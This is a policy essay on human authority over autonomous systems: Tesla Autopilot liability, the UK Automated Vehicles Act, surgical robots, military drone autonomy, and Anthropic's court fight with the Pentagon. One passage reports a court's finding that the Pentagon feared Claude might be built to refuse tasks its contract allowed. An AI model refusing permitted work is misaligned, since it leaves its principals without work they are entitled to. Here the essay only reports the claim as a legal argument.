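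The evidence against Tesla concerned its response to drivers like McGee. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned it back on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let him switch it on elsewhere. Tesla had said in an earlier commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

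Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

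Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 because the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla has appealed, and *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November the company again blamed the driver's recklessness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, supports the appeal and argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). If the cap were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

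The Chamber's objection has some merit, since a jury judging one terrible crash is poorly placed to design a safety system for millions of cars. But the plaintiffs' case did not depend on a new invention, because Tesla's software already counted strikeouts and detected the type of road, and could have used either to keep Autopilot off.

### British law moves responsibility to a company

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* avoids part of this dispute by specifying in advance who is responsible for the driving. It applies only to vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving. A car like McGee's, which needs constant supervision, would not qualify.

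Under the Act, the *user-in-charge* is a person who sits in an authorized car and could take control but is not doing so. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out, with an exception for certain vehicle failures. It does not protect someone who tampers with the car to use the self-driving system where it is not authorized.

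Another provision covers handovers that come too late. If the car's own action leads to an offence after the person has taken control, the person remains immune unless their driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. A manufacturer therefore could not escape blame by having its software switch off 1.65 seconds before a collision.

The law firm SHMA explains that responsibility for how the car drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a manufacturer or software developer. A vehicle with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the example of a driverless lorry that meets a situation it cannot resolve and stops at night. The operator would have to decide what to do next, as the person in the cab once did.

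A user-in-charge who claims the immunity must prove that the system was driving at the time, and the best evidence is in the car's data. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to that data as one of the most significant issues still open for insurers. The government aims to have the whole framework operating in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

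### Whether liability gives authority back

The British Act does not restore the human's final authority. It defines a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The Act treats the person in the seat as having no real control and therefore removes their blame. This is fairer than a moral crumple zone, but a human veto protects pedestrians no more than it did before.

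Damages are also unlikely to put attendants back into robotaxis. At $25 an hour, one attendant per car in a fleet of 3,000 would cost 2.7 times the *Benavides* verdict each year. A company that considered only money would hire attendants only if it expected them to prevent crashes costing more than that. Losing permission to operate is a greater threat. After the 2023 dragging crash, California suspended Cruise's permits, and about a year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent billions of dollars.

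Liability can have more effect where a human is already in the driver's seat. Locking out a driver after repeated strikeouts costs a manufacturer almost nothing per car, so even a small risk of a large verdict justifies it. Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits after the verdict, according to Jalopnik, but a settlement pays the victims without requiring any change to the software.

The way courts divide fault could still reward companies for keeping a nominal driver to share the blame. The jury assigned two thirds of the blame to McGee, which reduced Tesla's share of roughly $129 million in compensation to about $43 million. If a Cybercab with no driver caused the same crash, Tesla might have to pay all of it. Full liability does, however, give a company a good reason to make driverless cars safe.

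### Why surgery still pays for a surgeon

Surgery needs automation more than taxis do, because a shortage of surgeons leaves patients untreated. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States would be short of 10,100 to 19,900 surgeons by 2036. In 2015 the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that the world needed 143 million more operations each year, mostly in poorer countries. A robot that could do part of an operation well might let each surgeon treat more patients.

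Hospitals also want shorter operations. *Understanding Costs of Care in the Operating Room* (Childers and Maggard-Gibbons, 2018) puts the cost of an operating room in California at $36 to $37 a minute, so a robot that saved 20 minutes would be worth over $700 per operation. SRT-H would not yet save time, because it was slower than a human surgeon.

Telesurgery saves travel but does not reduce the hours of surgery each patient needs, and keeping a local team on standby can increase the number of staff required. It still creates a market for limited autonomy, because a robot that could safely finish a stitch during an interruption would be more useful than one that can only freeze.

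The financial incentive to remove the surgeon is weaker than the incentive to remove a taxi driver, because the buyer of the robot often does not pay the surgeon. In the United States, insurers commonly pay the surgeon's fee separately from the hospital's, so a hospital that bought an autonomous robot might not keep the money saved on the surgeon. The manufacturer does not employ the surgeon either. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, earned about $5.1 billion of its $8.4 billion revenue in 2024 from instruments and accessories, many of which hospitals replace after a set number of uses. Intuitive therefore earns more when hospitals perform more operations, whether or not software does some of the work.

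Payment rules also limit how many operations one surgeon can supervise. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays anaesthesiologists to direct up to four cases at once. A surgeon who oversees trainees must be present for the critical parts of each operation, so those parts cannot overlap. If insurers treated robots like trainees, a surgeon could hand over the routine stages but could supervise only one operation at a time during the most dangerous ones.

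A manufacturer that wants to give a surgical robot more autonomy has to satisfy the FDA, which clears many devices because they resemble ones already on the market. Few existing devices resemble a robot that decides where to cut, so its maker may need to run new clinical trials, as Monogram did for its knee robot. Hospitals are also cautious buyers, because a surgical robot can cost more than a million dollars before training and maintenance, and a purchasing committee has to justify that expense with operations the hospital can perform and bill for now.

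Malpractice law gives manufacturers a reason to keep the surgeon in charge. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, which most US states accept, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who decides how to use the product. The surgeon therefore bears some of the legal risk, much as McGee did for Tesla. But in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), which concerned a patient injured in robotic prostate surgery, Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot. If a robot made its own decisions during surgery, its manufacturer would find it harder to argue that the doctor had made the choice that injured the patient.

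## Military pressure to remove the human

Malpractice law gives the maker of a surgical robot a reason to keep the surgeon in charge, but armed forces rarely face lawsuits over their drones. Four pressures push them to give machines more authority: enemy jamming, the speed of some engagements, a shortage of operators, and fear of a rival's lead. Each one removes the human from a different part of the attack, though advocates of autonomous weapons often present them as a single argument.

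### Jamming

Jamming cuts off the pilot's control in the last seconds of flight. Terminal guidance counters this by letting the drone finish an attack on a target the pilot has already locked. CSIS's interviewees reported much higher success rates for drones with autonomous navigation, which explains why soldiers want the software. But this gain comes from automating the flight, and the pilot still chooses the target while the link works.

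Ukraine and Russia also fly some drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands that no radio jammer can block. The pilot stays in control, and can see the target until impact and turn the drone away at the last moment. The cable adds weight, can snag on trees, and usually limits the drone's range to about 20 kilometres.

A drone like the Hornet, which Ukraine can send more than 100 miles behind the front, flies too far to use a cable. Jamming is therefore a much stronger argument for autonomy at long range, where the person who launches the drone is also least likely to have seen the target.

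### Speed of engagement

Some attacks are over before a person could respond. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second, while drivers in Zhang and colleagues' review took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over driving. Israel's Trophy system, which shoots at rockets approaching a tank, therefore fires automatically. Warships have longer to respond. A missile skimming the sea at twice the speed of sound hits a ship about 40 seconds after appearing over the horizon, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun has an automatic mode for such attacks.

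These weapons fire at munitions, which cannot surrender or turn out to be civilians. The case for automatic fire is weaker when the target might be an aircraft with people on board, as the British Tornado crew's deaths showed, and weaker still for most attacks on ground targets. A drone crew hunting a parked lorry chooses when to attack and can usually look at it for another ten seconds. Speed could become a better argument if drones increasingly fight other drones, because the pace of the fighting would then depend on how fast the machines on both sides act.

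### Too few operators

*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day. If each drone needed a crew of three for an hour, flying that many a day would take roughly 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. An army of several hundred thousand can find that many people, so the shortage of operators is probably not just one of numbers. Skill also matters, because in CSIS's figures highly skilled operators succeed on a far larger share of missions than is typical for small, cheap drones.

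The number of operators matters more when an army launches many drones at once to overwhelm a defence. If each drone needs its own pilot, a thousand drones need a thousand pilots. If the drones fly themselves and each operator supervises ten, 100 operators are enough. If every drone found a target at the same moment and each check took 30 seconds, the 100 operators would finish in five minutes, while a single operator would need more than eight hours.

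A shortage of pilots is thus a good reason to automate flying but not approval, unless commanders assign very few people or the drones lose their communication links. The Pentagon seems to expect to need people, since it will create new career paths for soldiers who specialize in autonomous warfare, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

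### The rivalry as a game

Fear of falling behind a rival can push a state to remove the human even if its own commanders see no need to. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) describes American plans for thousands of autonomous drones, whose stated purpose was to keep pace with China. At the time, China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed an American-led pledge to use military AI responsibly.

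A simple game shows why two states might both remove the human and both regret it. Each state chooses whether a person must approve every attack. Removing that person costs a state *c*, through accidents, strikes on its own troops and unwanted escalation. If only one state does so, it also gains an advantage *g* at the other's expense. If both do so, the advantages cancel out and the costs remain. With *g* = 3 and *c* = 1, in arbitrary units, the payoffs are as follows, with state A's first:

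| | B keeps the human | B removes the human |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the human | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A removes the human | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

A does better by removing its human whether B keeps its own (2 instead of 0) or removes it (−1 instead of −3). The same is true for B, so both end up with −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept the human. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *g* is larger than *c*. If *g* is smaller than *c*, each state does best by keeping the human whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty.

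When *g* is larger, restraint requires verification. Suppose the two states agree to keep the human, and each has a probability *p* of catching the other cheating before the cheat gains any advantage. The state that catches its rival then removes its own humans too. A cheat can expect a payoff of (1 − *p*)*g* − *c*, so honesty pays if:

*p* > 1 − *c*/*g*

With the numbers in the table, each state would have to catch more than two thirds of cheating. If the advantage from autonomy were 1.2 instead of 3, catching a sixth would be enough. Good verification can therefore make up for a large advantage, and less verification is needed when the advantage is small.

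Restraint also depends on what each state believes about its rivals. A state convinced that a rival has already removed the human does better to do the same, even if the belief is false.

Verification looks difficult because a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting. Inspecting the software could also reveal how the weapon works. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, warned in November 2026 that American negotiators should watch what information they get from China in return for what they share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

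There is more reason to hope that the advantage is small. The large gain in Ukraine came from automating the end of the flight, whereas *g* in this game is the extra gain from also removing human approval, and nobody has published a good measurement of that. It might be small for short-range attacks over a working link and large for long-range attacks under jamming. But planners may overestimate it, because they see additional hits immediately, while an accident or an unwanted escalation may be years away. The game also gives each state a single choice, whereas real armed forces can loosen approval requirements gradually, one type of target at a time, which gives a rival no clear moment to object.

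### From Replicator to Project Agincourt

American policy since 2023 has mostly aimed to field more drones sooner, leaving the human role to other documents. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control. Experts told Bajak that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially of swarms. Replicator missed its target, and press reports in 2025 said that only hundreds of vehicles had been delivered by the deadline.

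On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" military. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow the Defense Department "any lawful use". Under such a contract, a supplier cannot insist on a human role that the law does not require. The department's Directive 3000.09 still applies, but the department can rewrite it.

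Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced plans for a 12th combatant command, the Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have powers similar to those of a military service. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Weeks, 2026), an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, says that Congress must approve the command first. Hegseth complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", referring to the process of buying weapons.

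The preparatory programme, Project Agincourt, brings soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop weapons quickly. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, MeriTalk reports. They want the command in place by 1 October 2027. They also promised not to declare any system ready "on paper", because commanders must be able to use it in combat.

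Testing weapons in combat is useful because a drone that works on a test range may fail when jammed, and an army that learns this only after buying 10,000 of them has wasted its money. But if evaluators count only targets destroyed, the operator's veto will look like a defect, because they will record a failure when a drone breaks off after its operator could not confirm the target. They may also record a success when a drone hits the wrong lorry. Counting mistaken attacks would correct this, but someone would have to investigate each strike, often in territory the enemy holds.

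Ukraine's drone units upload video of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits and exchange the points for more equipment. The scheme sends drones to the crews who use them best, and it also gives those crews a reason to prefer equipment that raises their number of confirmed hits.

Some people advising the Pentagon have a financial interest in whether humans keep final authority over drones. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* lists Palmer Luckey among the leaders of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare due in January 2027. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes the Altius drones. His knowledge of the technology is a good reason to consult him, but his company would gain from a large order for autonomous weapons.

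### Programmes in other countries

Other armed forces face the same pressures, though the evidence about their weapons is uneven.

| Country | Examples | What is known about the human role |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Drones with terminal guidance; the Hornet | Pilots choose targets for terminal guidance; outside experts say the Hornet can find its own |
| Russia | V2U | Ukrainian intelligence says it can select and attack targets with no operator; this comes from an enemy |
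| China | Drone swarms; a 2019 defence white paper that puts "intelligent warfare" on the horizon | The doctrine is public, but how far humans approve attacks is not |
| Israel | Harpy; Trophy | Neither needs approval for each attack; Harpy attacks radars and Trophy attacks incoming munitions |

The strongest evidence of weapons that attack without a human approving each attack comes from two Israeli weapons, which predate the current enthusiasm for AI and have targets that are unusually easy to define. There is least evidence about China, the rival that American officials mention most, which allows the kind of mistaken belief that can end restraint in the game.

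### Anthropic's two exceptions

The "any lawful use" clause brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude language models the US military had used since 2024. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon nonetheless gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

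Anthropic's and the Pentagon's stated views on weapons were closer than their ensuing fight suggests. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He offered to help with research to make it more reliable. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the Pentagon wanted to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement".

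The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how the military could use Claude. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

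The contract language the Pentagon then offered "made virtually no progress" on Anthropic's two exceptions, the company said, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused Anthropic of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk.

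### Two courts reach opposite results

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but held that it could not punish Anthropic by banning every defence contractor from dealing with the company.

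The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dealt with the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the statute concerned the company's conduct, whatever its motives. It found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion at length). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge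 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the statute covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

The courts also stressed different facts about how those restrictions work. Lin found that the ban on autonomous warfare was only a contract term, and that Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the military used Claude. The appeals court emphasized that the company builds restrictions into its models. Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic shapes a model's behaviour during training and loses control of it after delivery. The appeals court was worried about what the company might build into a later version.

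On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request because it saw no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in late November.

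### What a supplier can protect

Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier can refuse to help remove the human but can do little to keep one in place. Anthropic could not see whether the military respected its terms. Training the model to refuse certain requests would only partly make up for that. If an officer asks a language model to rank 50 vehicles by military value, the model may have no information about whether a person will check the list or a drone will act on it.

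The supplier's remaining option is to withdraw, and the military can then buy from someone else. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October. Many attack drones don't need such a supplier. A military can use a cheap guidance module like The Fourth Law's without approval from any company that makes large language models.

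Other suppliers may still obtain similar terms. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", Broadband Breakfast reports. This makes it harder to explain Anthropic's treatment by the restriction alone, though the companies may differ over who interprets it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a broader explanation on CNBC on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. But the court record in California describes only the two exceptions as still in dispute.

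The Pentagon has a serious argument about legitimacy. Elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how a country fights, and a commander cannot rely on a supplier that may object halfway through an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes this case for a think tank aligned with Trump. The argument holds even for people who support Anthropic's two exceptions, because another company could use the same power to demand less human control.

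But the argument is a better reason to change suppliers than to blacklist one. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that other companies will avoid setting safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A law requiring a human role would avoid both problems because it would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

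### Twenty seconds per name

Even a contract or law that required human approval could leave the human little to do. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and that at one point it listed up to 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

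If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking that a person is male would catch very few of these errors, since the system listed mostly men.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to independently examine each target and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and additional military restrictions. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the officers spoke anonymously and no independent body has audited the system. The two accounts also address partly different questions, since a rule requiring independent examination does not establish how long analysts spent on each one.

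Lavender was a decision-support system, not a robot. It produced names, people ordered the strikes, and aircrews carried out the bombing. On paper, a human was in the loop for every attack, so the arrangement would satisfy a ban on fully autonomous weapons. If the officers' testimony is accurate, the humans had causal power but almost no epistemic access, like the Patriot crew in 2003. That crew had about a minute to assess one aircraft, three times as long as the officer spent on a name, and they faced a deadline he did not because the aircraft was approaching.

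### Why armed forces want to keep people

Armed forces have their own reasons, apart from law or ethics, to keep humans involved. These reasons are part of *c* in the game, so they favour restraint even without a treaty.

One reason to keep a human in control is to prevent unintended escalation. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A machine might also have a rule for that case, but only if someone had thought to include it. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2020, the speed of the players' autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. A single game with imagined weapons is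 weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows a plausible way it could start.

Avoiding strikes on one's own side is a more everyday concern. In Ukraine both armies use similar vehicles, including captured ones, and a drone that recognizes a type of tank may not recognize whose it is. A pilot with a good picture and a radio can ask the nearest unit. As the Patriot shootdowns showed, a person without that information is little help, so the benefit depends on a working link and up-to-date knowledge of where friendly troops are.

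Commanders also have to trust a weapon before they will use it near their own soldiers. If a commander cannot predict where a swarm will search, he has to keep his troops well away from it and may have to give up ground they could have held. If he can call the swarm back, he can send it closer to them. A human veto therefore makes the weapon more useful to him, but he loses that benefit when jamming cuts the link.

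## What the rules require and whether compliance can be checked

A commander who counts on recalling a drone swarm needs someone to have built and tested that function and trained the crew to use it. Rules are meant to ensure this, but they achieve little if nobody can detect violations. California's 30-second limit for answering robotaxi hotlines is easy to check because phone records show how long callers waited. For most other rules on human authority over robots, it is harder to say what evidence would show a violation and who could obtain it.

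### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said the word is deliberately flexible. On that view, a person who decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon can exercise enough judgment without controlling each attack.

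If a commander sent a radar-hunting drone over 100 or even 1,000 square kilometres for six hours, an inspector could establish the area, the duration and what the commander knew about civilians there, but the directive contains no figures to compare them with. This flexibility is useful because a limit that suits a gun defending a ship would make no sense for a drone over a city. Courts also apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", but they publish their judgments, and each one makes the next easier to predict. The directive has no comparable body of decisions.

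Some of its other duties are easier to check.

| Duty in the directive | Fact that would show a breach |
|---|---|
| Senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | A weapon in service with no approval, exemption or waiver on file |
| The armed services certify that operators have been trained | An operator without a certificate |
| A weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and area breaks off or asks for input | A flight log of an attack outside the area |
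| The controls show the weapon's status and how to switch functions off | Trained operators who cannot tell, in a test, which mode the weapon is in |
| The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment | None specified |

The approval, known as senior review, must come from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment or munitions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. A missing signature would be the clearest breach of the directive, but the review files are not public. Congress gets more information through annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous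 weapons, which it has required through 2029.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets "substantially differ" from those already approved. This rule is hard to enforce for software trained by machine learning, because engineers can retrain it between flights without changing anything visible. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A system like Lavender, which Israeli officers described as a database that suggested names for air strikes, would probably fall outside the directive, as would an unarmed drone that found targets for artillery.

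President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version appears to have been published by early December. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so legislators may learn of one before the public does.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and attributed this policy to the directive. But the directive defines a class of weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and sets out how to get them approved. The official's statement can be true only if the "critical" decision is the decision to launch. Michael Horowitz, who studied automation bias, was in charge of updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022.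 He is less worried about the revision than some Democrats in Congress are. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but also wants a law that puts humans at the centre of decisions to use force.

### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed such a law in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements that say more about what it means. As described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would need:

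- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

The last of these would help investigators most. If a drone hit the wrong lorry and its makers could not produce a record of why it chose that lorry, they would have broken the law, whatever "appropriate" means. If the drone used a neural network, the record could include the camera image and the software's confidence in the match, but only a partial account of the software's logic.

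The requirement for a way to intervene is less clear, because it could apply to a weapon's design or to the attack itself. The pilot of an attack drone with terminal guidance can call it off until jamming cuts the link. That drone complies if the law applies to the design, but it may not comply in the last 18 seconds, when intervention matters most, if the law applies to the attack.

The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accidents that a person prevented would then at least appear in the records, which could correct a bias in how organizations judge their reviewers. But to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two thirds. The same committee urged the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

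None of this was law at the start of December. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee approved the draft 18–9. On 14 July, the full Senate voted 50–46 to start debating it, but needed 60 votes to proceed. The House passed its own version eight days later, 219–206, with a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Both the House bill and the Senate committee's draft include some form of incident reporting, which gives that part a better chance of surviving.

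Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle it together with defence spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). Lawmakers face a government shutdown if they do not agree on funding by 11 December. If they do not pass the defence bill before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

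### What auditors found in ten military AI projects

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the Pentagon follows its existing guidance. The Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO questioned officials about ten of these uses, including systems that recognize targets automatically.

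KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports the officials' answers. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) words the second answer differently, as "no requirements" matching the tenets. That wording could describe a project that had ignored the tenets or one whose requirements were unfinished, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

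Ten selected projects can't show how common these problems are among the 378, and not all ten were weapons. But the answers came from the officials themselves, who had little reason to exaggerate their own shortcomings. An official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system cannot promise that a human will notice when it fails.

The ten projects may not have broken any rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles, from which the tenets evolved. But if an official finds a project's requirements inconsistent with the tenets, someone still has to show which binding duty the project breached.

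The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which could check compliance, is short of staff. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorized posts, and officials told auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were unlikely to fill more during a reorganization. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. A working council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting how often it should meet. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the charter but had not carried them out by 22 October.

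### What Trump and Xi agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced another commitment on 20 November 2026, after President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he gave a narrower version in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

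A drone that chose and destroyed a single lorry without approval would violate the first version but probably not the second, because one lorry is not a major operation. Even an invasion with thousands of such drones would probably satisfy the second version, since a general would have ordered it. An army seems very unlikely to launch a major operation with no human involved.

Neither government appears to have published a text of the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and that both must still decide which operations count as major. In the earlier game between two rival states, restraint depended on each side's chance of catching the other cheating, but the US and China have not said what would count as cheating.

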